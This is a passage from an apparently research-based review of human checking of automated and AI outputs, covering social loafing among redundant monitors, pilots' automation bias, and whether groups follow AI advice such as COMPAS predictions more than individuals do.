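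The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, as Skitka notes, so it cannot directly measure what the second pilot added. But even if every pilot flying alone would have shut the engine down, the second pilot prevented at most one shutdown in 20. With so few crews, the true shutdown rate among all such crews could be as low as about 75 per cent, so the benefit could be larger. If the two pilots in each crew had erred independently, each would have had to fall for the warning about 97 per cent of the time for both to do so 95 per cent of the time. Either almost any pilot would have fallen for the warning, or the two pilots' errors were closely linked.

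Following the warning may also have been sensible, even on weak evidence, because ignoring a real engine fire is usually far more dangerous than shutting down a healthy engine. But in questionnaires, the pilots said that a warning message alone would not convince them that a fire was real. They also believed they had seen other information confirming the warning, although there was none.

That mistaken belief weakens one of the main advantages of having a second person. An unsure pilot may ask a colleague whether the other instruments agree, and a colleague who has seen the same warning may sincerely say yes. Accident investigators face a similar problem when they interview a crew, because two matching accounts may both come from the same false warning.

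The simulator presented only one false instruction of this kind, so the study provides little evidence about commission errors in general. It included more chances for omission errors, and the results resembled those of the students. According to Wood, neither training nor prompts to verify reduced omissions. Pilots were more likely to notice the events that mattered most to flight safety, such as a failure to level off at the chosen altitude, than less critical ones, such as a mistake with a radio call while cruising. If both pilots prioritize the same events, the second pilot helps least with the events the first is already likely to miss.

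The crews did cross-check at one point, verifying that they had selected the correct engine after deciding to shut one down. Wood attributes this to a switch to rule-based behaviour, in which pilots follow a learned procedure.

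## Do people check less when someone else is checking too?

Skitka's pairs may have gained so little because of social loafing, with each partner looking less carefully than a person working alone would have. To test this, researchers have to count checks as well as errors. The classic demonstrations of loafing involve no machines. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, cites experiments in which people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope with others than alone.

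### Why a second checker might loaf

The psychologists Karau and Williams argued in a 1993 review that people work hard on a shared task only to the extent that they expect their effort to lead to a result they value. Checking a machine's output together gives them little reason to expect that. One diligent person can usually do the whole check, so a second person's work often duplicates it. If a supervisor sees only the team's result, nobody can tell who did the checking. And a reliable machine is right most of the time, so most checks find nothing wrong.

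Working with a partner can also make people work harder. Some try to outdo the partner when others can see who contributed what, and some make up for a partner who seems to be doing badly. Loafing is therefore most likely when the partner seems competent and others can't see who contributed what. Safety researchers call assigning two people to the same check "human redundancy". Both conditions are met when the two are trained colleagues who report only a joint result.

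### A chemical plant and a partner next door

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly. They had 36 people, nearly all of them students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Participants did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed 144 reaction chambers in turn. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis such as "temperature high" and the action it was about to take. Participants could accept this or check it against the raw data by clicking on two readings. They started with five seconds, and each click added three more. A trial counted as fully cross-checked only if the person opened both readings.

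The researchers told everyone that the system was quite reliable but not perfect. In fact it never failed, because they wanted participants to come to trust it as operators trust a dependable machine. Some participants did all three tasks alone. The researchers told others that the person at the next workstation was also supervising the system, that both were responsible for it, and that only their joint performance would count. These partners met beforehand, and each had to wait for the other to log in, but the link between their computers was fake. A partition separated them, they could not talk, and neither learned what the other had checked.

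| | Trials fully cross-checked (of 144) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| Person with a supposed partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Pair, counting a trial if either partner checked it | 125.00 | 87% |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

People with a partner checked about a quarter less than people working alone (p = 0.03). Pairs did better than single people, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

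The last row is calculated from the solo rate. People working alone skipped 22 per cent of the trials, so two people working independently would both skip just under 5 per cent, or seven trials. The pairs left 19 unchecked. A second person should have added about 25 checked trials but added about 13, so loafing removed roughly half of the expected gain. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that loafing effects "fully compensate" the gain, but the difference between pairs and individuals may be real even though it missed significance in so small a sample. The published test also appears to treat the 36 participants as 36 separate scores, although two partners share one team score, so the evidence about pairs is probably weaker than it looks.

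The pairs were ahead mainly in the first two of the twelve blocks. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as they gained practice, people with a partner checked slightly less, and the gap almost closed. A longer shift might widen the difference in effort, or a single visible failure might reverse it, since nobody in this experiment ever saw a check catch one. People with a partner reported no less motivation than people working alone, but they agreed much less that they were solely responsible for the monitoring.

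Two earlier studies with similar tasks, by Domeinski and colleagues in 2007 and Manzey and colleagues in 2013, found that people with a supposed partner checked less and were more likely to make omission errors. As Cymek and colleagues explain, neither study could show whether a pair still did better than one person, because people working alone scored so close to the maximum that pairs could hardly score higher.

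### Expecting a score of one's own

If people loaf because their individual contributions can't be seen, making those contributions visible should reduce loafing. Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments that tested this with automation that sometimes failed. Participants worked alone, with a partner while expecting only a team evaluation, or with a partner while expecting individual feedback after the experiment.

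Partners who expected no individual feedback checked significantly less than people working alone and found 25 per cent fewer failures. Even together, they did no better than one person. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as a pair they did better than one person.

The feedback was to come only at the end, so it could not have taught anyone how to spot a failure, and expecting it was enough to produce the effect. By contrast, the feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues helped students judge their adviser.

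Whether a 25 per cent loss wipes out the benefit of a second person depends on how good people are alone. Let r be the share of failures that a person working alone catches, and let s be the proportion by which each partner falls short of that. If the partners err independently, the pair beats one person working alone only when

r < (1 − 2s) / (1 − s)²

If each person catches 25 per cent fewer errors when paired (s = 25 per cent), a pair does better than one person only when each would catch less than 89 per cent alone. People who would each catch 60 per cent alone catch 45 per cent each when paired, and about 70 per cent together. People who would each catch 95 per cent alone catch 71 per cent each when paired, and about 92 per cent together, which is worse than one person working alone. If each person's catch rate falls by half, a pair can never do better than one person. Loafing is therefore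 most likely to cancel the benefit of a second checker when individuals already catch most errors.

### One check after another

The partners in these experiments supposedly watched the system at the same time. In hospitals and airports, one person often checks after another, so it matters whether the second person can see what the first decided.

Cymek describes two experiments, published with Manzey in 2022, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. When the second checker could not see the first one's verdicts, neither loafed. When the verdicts were visible and nearly always right, the second checker did much less checking and found fewer defects, without putting more effort into the other tasks. The pairs still checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

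The 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. In each, about 20 people working alone and about 40 working in pairs searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for 36 hidden letters E among many letters F. The images were blurred until a participant moved a sharpening tool over them, which let Cymek record how much of each image people examined and for how long.

In the first experiment, second inspectors did not see their partner's marks. Neither partner spent less time or covered less of the images than people working alone. Individuals found 40 per cent of the letters and pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 65 per cent expected from two people working independently. Pairs also made more false alarms, 3.0 over the whole set against 1.6 for individuals.

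In the other experiment, second inspectors saw marks they believed came from their partner. The marks actually came from a script, which placed them correctly for the first three quarters of the images and then omitted them. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was significant. In the final images, nine letters had no marks. Second inspectors found 3.05 of them on average, people working alone found 3.21, and pairs found 6.06.

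Cymek suggests that loafing is a smaller risk when people have only one task to do, but notes that these experiments also differed from the 2022 ones in other ways. How good the partner appears to be also matters. In a 1997 study by Conte and Jacobs, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who checked after a less reliable colleague did not. In a study of ultrasonic testing, inspectors who believed their colleague was very experienced searched as successfully as other inspectors, probably because they could see that the colleague had found only 66 per cent of the flaws.

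A person who sees an accurate AI's answer before looking at the case is in much the same position as someone checking after a very reliable colleague. Because people in most offices and hospitals have competing work, the large drop in effort in the 2022 result is the more relevant warning.

### When a larger crew does worse than one person

Loafing reduces the benefit of adding a second person. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding people can make a system less safe. He was writing about the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. In Sagan's model, as set out in Bunn's reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), one guard alone is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The third column of this table applies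 the model to people checking a machine, assuming their errors are otherwise independent. The last two columns use Bunn's alternatives, in which each added person lowers everyone's effectiveness by a proportion of what is left.

| People checking | Each catches (15 points lost per added person) | Crew catches (15 points lost) | Crew catches (15% lost) | Crew catches (5% lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
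| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a crew of two does best, four do about as well as one, and six catch nothing. Under either of Bunn's alternatives, adding people helps at first and then makes little difference. Bunn finds the proportional version more plausible, because experienced operators around the world use large guard forces, which they probably wouldn't do if six guards were useless. Each guard may even be more effective in a larger force, because a small force that expects to lose a fight may run away.

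Nobody had the data to choose between these curves. In the chemical plant experiment, a supposed partner lowered the share of trials each person checked from 78 to 59 per cent, a larger drop than Sagan assumed for a second person. We can't tell from this whether a third or fourth person would lower it by as much again.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument and found that loafing alone made a guard force inefficient, but did not cause extra guards to reduce security. Security fell when a fault could defeat the whole force at once, such as a guard secretly working for the attackers, and loafing made that damage worse. When people check an AI, the nearest equivalent is an error on which everyone defers to the machine. Extra checkers cannot catch that error, and if they also loaf, they catch fewer of the other errors.

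### Loafing beside a machine

The partner can also be a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others checked boards that a robot arm had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot's marks were correct for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter it missed five of 24 defects.

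People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and people with the robot found 3.30. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07 for the reported statistic. Both groups uncovered about 90 per cent of each image, spent the same time on it, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that people with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw.

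The robot still improved the overall result. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so a person who left those marks alone and found 3.3 of the other five would finish with about 94. People working alone found about 80 per cent, or 77. But losing one defect in five matters much more if the person's job is to find what the robot misses.

This may not have been social loafing. The experiment compared people who had a robot's marks with people who had none, and Skitka's students also missed events that their aid did not announce, although nobody had described the aid as a teammate. To separate social loafing from automation bias, a study would need to show everyone the same marks but have some people believe they come from a colleague, some from a robot partner and some from a piece of software. In an earlier study by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags alone or with a partner. They performed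 no worse beside a human or a robot than alone, though they tended to report trying least with the robot. People also don't always shift responsibility to a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held themselves more responsible for a moral failure when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person.

### Teams that use language models

Checking a language model's work takes more effort than clicking on two readings, so people save more effort by skipping it. In *Less Deliberate in Teams*, Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues (2026) followed 96 students in a data analytics course for one semester as they alternated between three individual homework assignments and three stages of a team project. After each, the students reported whether they had used a language model and how they had checked its output.

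On average, 84 per cent used a model for individual work and 64 per cent for team work. Among those who used one, the share who ran tests on its output fell from 59.5 per cent in individual work to 20.5 per cent in team work, and the share who did no checking rose from 3.7 to 8.1 per cent.

The first project stage makes this comparison harder to interpret, because students were choosing a topic and finding data and had no code to test. The published figures imply that in the two later stages, which involved coding, about 22 per cent of users ran tests and about 5 per cent did no checking. The planning stage therefore accounts for most of the rise in not checking at all, but not for most of the drop in testing. Students in teams still looked over the model's work, but were much less likely to run tests, which take more effort.

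Nizamani and colleagues consider it plausible that responsibility is diffused, with each member assuming that another will catch the errors. Division of labour could also explain the difference, since a student who wrote the report may have had no code to test while a teammate tested everything. If each member of a team of four had an independent 22 per cent chance of running tests, at least one would do so 63 per cent of the time, about the rate for a student working alone. The students reported only their own behaviour, so the study cannot show whether the finished team projects received less testing.

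In a smaller study, *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) had seven groups of four people brainstorm and evaluate ideas with a chatbot, and concluded that AI does not inherently increase social loafing. Some participants left the work to the chatbot, but most used it to extend their own ideas. Seven groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and brainstorming has no wrong answer for a group to overlook. How software presents the AI may also matter. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) had pairs of people work with an AI agent under three interface designs. One member of each pair reported less loafing with the "Roundtable" design than with the other two, while the other member reported no difference.

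### What feedback and named responsibility can fix

Expecting an individual score restored people's effort in Cymek's 2018 experiments, but giving such scores at work requires knowing which errors each person should have caught. Airports partly solve this problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. An employer could likewise plant known errors in an AI's output and score each reviewer on them. Where the right answer stays unknown, as in many parole decisions, the employer could still record whether each reviewer had opened the underlying file. But that might only encourage people to open files, not to check them carefully. In the circuit-board study, people with the robot searched as much of each board for as long as people without it, and still found fewer defects.

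Trying harder also doesn't help when neither checker has the necessary knowledge. In the study by He and colleagues, medical trainees worked alone and still tended to misread the same scans.

Naming a responsible person addresses a different problem, that nobody may start the review. Engineers at Meta review one another's code changes and can send a review request to a whole team. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a randomised trial with 12,500 authors of code changes. For half of them, when they named only a team, the software also named one of the three most suitable reviewers, chosen at random. Changes then spent 11.6 per cent less time in review, and reviewers spent no less time on each one. The trial measured speed, so it does not show whether a named reviewer catches more errors.

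By contrast, *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser and found that review requests sent to a group were associated with fewer later bugs than requests sent to an individual, at nearly the same speed. This may be because someone who knows that part of the code can pick up a group request. But Mozilla's software also sends many changes to groups automatically, according to the files they affect, so the two kinds of request cover different work. The researchers adjusted for the size of a change and many other factors, but the study was observational, so the changes sent to groups may have been safer to begin with.

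Neither company was testing how people check AI output, and both studies are more about who takes on a review than how two people share one. Where a rule requires two people to check the same output, naming only one of them as responsible for the result could even lead the other to check less carefully.

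## Do groups follow AI advice more than individuals do?

Even if two people look carefully and make independent mistakes, they still have to give the machine's advice the right weight. If people rely on a machine more in a group than they would alone, the second person may end up confirming its errors. Research on how people treat advice from one another suggests that groups would rely on a machine less.

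### How pairs of people treat outside advice

The weight on advice, which measures how far a numerical estimate moves towards the advice, has a simple formula:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that 40 per cent of American households own a pet, hears a stranger's guess of 60 per cent and settles on 46. The estimate has moved 6 of the 20 points towards the stranger's guess, so the weight given to that guess is 0.3. Staying at 40 would give a weight of 0, moving to 50 would give 0.5, and moving to 60 would give 1.

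Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller compared individuals with pairs in *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012). According to Medical Xpress (2012), 252 people estimated nine quantities about American geography, demographics and commerce, either alone or in pairs after a discussion. They then saw the estimates of other individuals and pairs and could revise their own. Participants could earn a $30 bonus in each of the two rounds, but lost $1 for every percentage point an answer was off.

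Individuals gave the advice an average weight of 0.32, and pairs gave it 0.20. Pairs were more confident in their own estimates, which statistically helped to explain why they gave the advice less weight. But they were no better than individuals at judging whose estimate was more accurate. If they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did, their revised estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

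Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected that pairs have a good reason to listen to advice less than individuals do, because a pair's estimate already contains two opinions. If everyone is equally good at the task, a pair should give the adviser's opinion a third of the weight, while someone deciding alone should give it half. Minson and Mueller (2013) replied in the same journal.

Minson and Mueller replied that the pair's two opinions were not independent. The partners had discussed each question without first committing to individual answers, as people often do at work, and discussion tends to give people a shared view. The pairs' first estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points, whereas averaging the estimates of two separate individuals would have given an error of 34.4 points. Minson and Mueller then calculated how much weight each side should have given the other to reach the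 correct answers. The table applies both standards to advice from one person.

| | Weight given | Ideal if opinions are independent | Ideal given the actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pair | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.53 |

If the opinions are independent, the pair falls 0.14 short of the ideal and the individual 0.18, so they are about equally stubborn. Based on the errors people actually made, the pair falls 0.34 short, nearly twice as far as the individual.

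The results of later replications fell between the two positions. Pairs who began their discussion immediately were slightly more accurate than individuals, and pairs whose members first wrote down separate answers were more accurate still. Both kinds of pair gave advice about two thirds of the weight that individuals gave it. People seem to give advice less weight because they are working in a pair, whether or not doing so has made them more accurate.

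If groups treat an AI as they treat a stranger's estimate, they should follow fewer of its wrong recommendations than individuals do and reject more of its right ones. But the result for strangers' estimates may not carry over, because people may not treat an algorithm's advice as one more opinion equal to their own, and because a group making a yes-or-no decision cannot move part of the way towards the advice.

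### Groups that predicted reoffending

Chiang and colleagues found that groups followed the AI more than individuals did. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who first judged without help whether eight defendants would reoffend. Of those who passed an attention check, 326 came back a few days later for the main experiment. They began with practice cases that showed the COMPAS prediction, and learned after each one whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right on 62.5 per cent of these cases and the average participant on 63.1 per cent, so the algorithm was about as accurate as they were. They then judged six test cases, with no feedback and a bonus of 40 cents for each correct answer.

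Group members met in a text chat and could move on only when everyone had selected the same prediction. The researchers had planned groups of three, but some members dropped out and the software removed others who did nothing for two minutes, so 43 of the 92 groups had only two people. The 93 individuals included 22 people who were meant to join a group but could not form one. This weakens the random assignment a little, although the two conditions did not differ significantly on the practice cases. Because the software removed idle people only from groups, group members may also have been somewhat more attentive.

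| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Wrong predictions followed (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Right predictions rejected (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.45). Groups accepted right predictions 13 percentage points more often than individuals did and wrong ones 15 points more often. Discussion therefore made people more willing to follow COMPAS but no better at telling when it was wrong.

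Following COMPAS was a reasonable policy in this task. In a pilot study, people who judged the same defendants without it were right 47.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three such people, judging independently, would be right about 46 per cent of the time, so combining their opinions would not have given a group reason to discount COMPAS, which was right on 56.7 per cent of the pool of defendants. Someone who copied every prediction would have done about as well as the groups did. A committee that was more accurate than its software could lose a good deal of accuracy by following it as closely.

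In the pilot, people who did not see COMPAS's predictions agreed with them in 42.3 per cent of cases. Individuals who saw the predictions agreed in 60 per cent, which suggests that the advice raised agreement by about 18 points. Deciding in a group added another 13 points.

### Confidence, fairness and credit

Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each decision. Individuals were much less confident when they went against COMPAS, but group members were not. Groups overruled wrong predictions less often than individuals did, but when they did, their members' average confidence was 4.09, compared with 3.81 for individuals. This difference only just reached significance (adjusted p = 0.047).

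Among defendants in the pool of cases who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4 per cent of Black defendants and 11.1 per cent of White ones. Groups followed COMPAS more than individuals did, yet their accuracy was nearly equal for the two races, at 56.9 per cent for Black defendants and 58.7 per cent for White ones. Individuals were right about Black defendants 48.4 per cent of the time, 14 points less often than about White defendants.

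This was the only significant difference among seven measures of fairness. Groups were no less likely than individuals to predict reoffending more often for Black defendants, and no more likely to treat two defendants alike when their files differed only in race. The p-value for equal accuracy was 0.028, and correcting for the three main measures would raise it to about 0.08. The result is worth testing again with more groups.

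At the end, participants used a pie chart to divide the credit for each correct decision, or the responsibility for each wrong one. Individuals split it between themselves and COMPAS, while group members also included their teammates. To compare the two, Chiang and colleagues divided each share by what an equal split would have given. COMPAS received 0.89 of an equal share of the credit from individuals (about 45 per cent of the total) and 0.96 from group members (about 32 per cent). Group members therefore gave COMPAS more credit only in the sense that they came closer to treating it as an equal partner. Groups and individuals assigned responsibility for wrong decisions in much the same way. The analysis counted each of a person's decisions as a separate observation, which makes the difference in credit look more certain than it is.

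People learned little about the algorithm from discussion either. When asked how strongly each fact about a defendant influenced the predictions, both individuals and group members gave answers that were almost unrelated to its actual influence (average correlations of 0.05 and 0.10, respectively).

### The algorithm as tie-breaker

In the chat logs, some groups opened their discussion with the prediction, and some members posted it again later to remind the rest of their group. Others worked out their own view and then cited the prediction in support, or recalled how often it had been wrong in the practice cases. Some groups never mentioned it.

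Sometimes the algorithm's prediction settled a disagreement. In one group of three, one member thought a car thief would probably reoffend and another thought he would not. The third suggested "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine", and the first, no longer sure, gave way. In another group, one member said that a case could go either way and that the machine predicted reoffending. A second member objected that it was only the defendant's second offence and that the first had been as a juvenile, and persuaded the others. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups side with the algorithm when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and overrule it when one member disagrees strongly.

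Disagreement must have been common, because on 80 per cent of the cases in the pilot, at least a fifth of people went against the majority. A simple calculation, which is not in the article, shows that tie-breaking could explain the whole gap between groups and individuals.

Suppose that group members judge independently and side with COMPAS as often as the individuals did, on 53 per cent of its wrong predictions and 63 per cent of its right ones. Suppose also that groups of three go with the majority, and that pairs go with their shared answer, or with the algorithm if they disagree. A pair then rejects a wrong prediction only if both members do, which happens 22 per cent of the time (0.47 × 0.47), so pairs follow 78 per cent of wrong predictions. A group of three follows a wrong prediction if at least two members do, which happens 54 per cent of the time. The overall rate is the average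 over the 43 pairs and 49 groups of three.

| | People alone, observed | Pairs, calculated | Threes, calculated | All groups, calculated | All groups, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions followed | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Right predictions followed | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The calculated and observed figures for groups are very close, even though the calculation assumes that being in a group does not increase anyone's trust in the algorithm. Almost all the extra over-reliance comes from the pairs. The result does not depend much on the assumption that people are equally likely to side with COMPAS on every case. If individuals were 20 points more likely to side with it on half of the cases and 20 points less likely on the other half, the calculated figures for all groups would be 0.63 and 0.74.

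A close fit does not prove the explanation, because other explanations could produce the same numbers. Chiang and colleagues suggest that people may anchor on the prediction, that a member who keeps repeating it may put pressure on the rest, and that people agree easily when someone proposes following the machine. The car-thief discussion shows that groups of three can deadlock if one member is undecided.

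Comparing pairs with groups of three would help separate these explanations. Tie-breaking alone predicts that pairs follow wrong predictions about 24 points more often than groups of three. Given the number of groups and the variation between them, a gap of that size would be more than three times its standard error, so it should be easy to detect. Pressure from other members would more likely make groups of three follow wrong predictions more often, since they contain more people to apply it. The article does not report results for the two sizes separately, although the data would allow it.

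In a further analysis, the researchers used first-round judgements to work out how far a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge swayed each participant. They called a group diverse if no two of its members were swayed in similar directions. The 13 diverse groups followed COMPAS in 60 per cent of cases, and the other 79 groups in 75 per cent (p = 0.033), but the diverse groups were no more accurate. They were also less even-handed by race, tending to judge a Black defendant less likely to reoffend than a White defendant with an identical file.

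Pairs meet this definition of diversity much more easily than groups of three. If people's judgements leaned in random directions, half of all pairs would qualify, but only one in sixteen groups of three. The diverse groups were therefore probably mostly pairs that often disagreed. If groups used the algorithm to break ties, these pairs should have followed it more than other groups did, but they followed it less. This suggests that tie-breaking isn't the whole explanation, but 13 groups are too few to settle the matter, and the researchers warn against reading much into the analysis.

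Evidence from people who hear other opinions but decide alone also suggests that the need to agree leads groups to follow AI. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), 428 people made decisions with an AI model, and some of them also saw the judgements of human peers. Seeing second opinions reduced over-reliance on the AI, especially when the peers' level of agreement was low, but it also increased under-reliance. So hearing from others does not by itself make people follow AI more. Someone deciding alone can treat a peer's dissent as a reason to overrule the AI, but a group that has to give one answer must first resolve the dissent, and adopting the AI's answer is a convenient way to do that.

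### Teams that solved logic puzzles

In an experiment by Natali and colleagues, groups showed less automation bias than individuals and got more answers right. The participants were master's students who met in person at their university. Twenty-two worked alone and the rest in teams of four. Everyone answered 19 multiple-choice puzzles, including number patterns, anagrams and deductions. A simulated chatbot gave an answer and a reason for each one. The researchers had it answer the first nine puzzles correctly, to win the students' trust, and then get six of the last ten wrong.

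Each puzzle took three minutes. In the first minute, all the students answered privately and rated their confidence. Those working alone then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to decide. Some teams also saw the AI's answer after the first minute and discussed the puzzle for two minutes. The other teams discussed it for one minute and gave a joint answer, then saw the AI's answer and had one more minute to give a final answer.

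| | Teams that saw the advice first | Teams that discussed first |
|---|---|---|
| Members' private answers, combined by confidence | 57.9% correct | 50.0% correct |
| Joint answer before the advice | none given | 57.9% correct |
| Final answer | 78.9% correct | 75.0% correct |

Students working alone finished with 69.1 per cent correct, almost the same as the AI's 68.4 per cent. Teams showed less automation bias than individuals, a statistically significant difference, but kept wrong first answers about as often.

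The article reports six teams, but the number is uncertain. Its statistical tests have 56 and 75 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of answers in each test, so they cover 57 and 76 answers. At 19 puzzles per team, that makes three teams and four teams, or seven in total. The reported averages of 2.71 women and 1.28 men per team also fit seven teams, with 19 women and nine men, but not six. However, seven teams of four and 22 individuals make 50 students, and the article counts 46.

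The sample was small, with seven teams receiving wrong advice only 42 times in total. The teams answered 76.7 per cent of the puzzles correctly, 7.6 points more than the individuals. Even if every answer counted as an independent observation, that gap would give a p-value of about 0.08, and answers from the same team are not independent. The teams' lead over the AI alone was not significant either. The result suggests that teams can do better with an AI, but the evidence is much weaker than for the difference in reliance that Chiang and colleagues found among 185 individuals and groups.

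### Advice before or after discussion

Teams that discussed before seeing the AI's advice showed less automation bias than teams that saw the advice first, but they were more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that early discussion can entrench a group's view, and they favour giving the advice after each member has answered privately but before the group discusses.

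The results could equally support discussing before seeing the advice. Teams that saw the advice first ended about four points ahead, but they had started eight points ahead, so the teams that discussed first gained more (25 points against 21). One kind of team also had two minutes with the advice, while the other had one. With three teams of one kind and four of the other, chance alone could explain the difference in final scores or in gains.

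*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports laboratory experiments in which teams worked on a prediction task. The researchers varied whether and when teams received an algorithm's advice. Teams made better decisions when the advice came early, because they adopted it more readily. But they also made less effort to understand the problem together and to work out which factors predicted the outcome.

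Early advice therefore helps when the algorithm is better than the team. The harm is likely to come later, when the team faces a kind of case that the algorithm handles badly, or when the team has to decide without it. Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure this harm.

### Answers that someone can prove

A student who has solved a puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, which matters a great deal in a discussion. Predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend cannot be proved this way, even when there are good reasons for them.

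The same people can therefore rely on AI more or less in a group than they do alone, depending on the task. Suppose two thirds of people, deciding alone, would follow a particular wrong recommendation. The table shows how often a group would follow it under two decision rules, assuming the members judge independently.

| How the group settles the matter | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
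| Anyone who sees the error can prove it to the others | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| The majority decides, and the AI settles ties | 67% | 89% | 74% |

When a group can prove which answer is right, each added member is another chance to catch the error, provided that members point out errors they see and share any decisive facts they hold. When it can't, a member who sees the error has only one vote, and most of the votes go the other way. Real discussions of puzzles fall short of the first row. When the teams talked for a minute before seeing any advice, their score rose only from 50.0 to 57.9 per cent, so discussion did not always bring out the right answer.

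In *When in Doubt!*, an experiment at Delft University of Technology, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2024) varied how well people could check an answer while keeping the task the same. They had 256 people work in pairs to choose the most efficient of ten routes for a trip. Half of the pairs had exact figures for factors such as traffic and weather, and half had only ranges or probabilities. Each pair planned three trips. For each trip, the partners chose a route separately, shared their choices in a text chat, saw an AI's suggestion and agreed on a final route. The AI was right on two of the three trips.

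| | Exact information | Uncertain information |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choices before discussion | 87% correct | 45% correct |
| Final joint choice | 91% correct | 51% correct |
| Final choices that match the AI | 65% | 43% |

With exact information, the pairs' final choice was right on 91 per cent of trips but matched the AI on only 65 per cent, so on at least 26 per cent of trips the pair was right and the AI was wrong. The AI was wrong on 33 per cent of trips, so the pairs must have rejected at least 78 per cent of its wrong suggestions. Their over-reliance rate was therefore at most 22 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the groups that judged defendants.

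When the information was uncertain, pairs relied on the AI too little. The AI was right on 67 per cent of trips, but pairs agreed with it on only 43 per cent, so they must have rejected at least a third of its right suggestions. Pairs were right on 51 per cent of trips, so they would have done better by copying the AI every time.

This result looks more like that of Minson and Mueller's pairs than that of the groups that judged defendants, who also had little information. The number of options may explain the difference. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, the AI's answer always matches one of theirs, which makes it two against one. When they pick different routes out of ten, the AI may well suggest a third, which supports neither partner. The partners in the trip experiment may also have anchored on the choices they made before seeing the advice.

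No one in Salimzadeh and Gadiraju's study planned trips alone with the AI, so the results cannot show whether pairs relied on it more or less than individuals would have. They do show that people's reliance on AI can vary widely within one kind of task, depending on how well they can check the answer. The number of constraints mattered less. Pairs given eight constraints instead of four chose worse routes (62 against 79 per cent correct), but their agreement with the AI fell only from 56 to 51 per cent, not a significant change.

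### Other differences between the experiments

The students and the online workers differed in more than their task. The students sat in the same room and could explain a solution aloud or point to the puzzle, while the workers were strangers who typed to one another. Chiang and colleagues caution that people who meet in person, know each other or have real expertise may behave differently.

The online workers also had a reason to end disagreements quickly. They could not go on to the next case until everyone had chosen the same answer, and the bonus for a correct answer was small, so agreeing to follow the machine saved time and risked little money. The students had to give a joint answer too, but they had a fixed three minutes for each puzzle, so they could not finish sooner by giving in. A committee with a long agenda has much the same reason to agree quickly as the workers did.

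The two experiments also used different measures. The over-reliance rate of Chiang and colleagues is broader than the automation bias that Natali and colleagues measured, because it also includes cases in which a group was wrong from the start.

The students' published scores do not show how often the teams followed wrong advice by the broader count. The seven teams gave 31 wrong final answers across all 19 puzzles. If every one matched a wrong suggestion from the AI, the teams followed 31 of the 42 wrong suggestions they received, or 74 per cent. The true rate could be much lower, but it could also match the online groups' 68 per cent.

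## What discussion does to a wrong recommendation

A group member who notices that the machine is wrong can stop the error only by telling the others and persuading them. One member did this in the 2023 experiment on reoffending, by pointing out that the defendant had offended only once before, as a juvenile. Research on group discussion gives several reasons to doubt that this usually happens, though the case for sharing a decision assumes it does.

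### Facts that only one person knows

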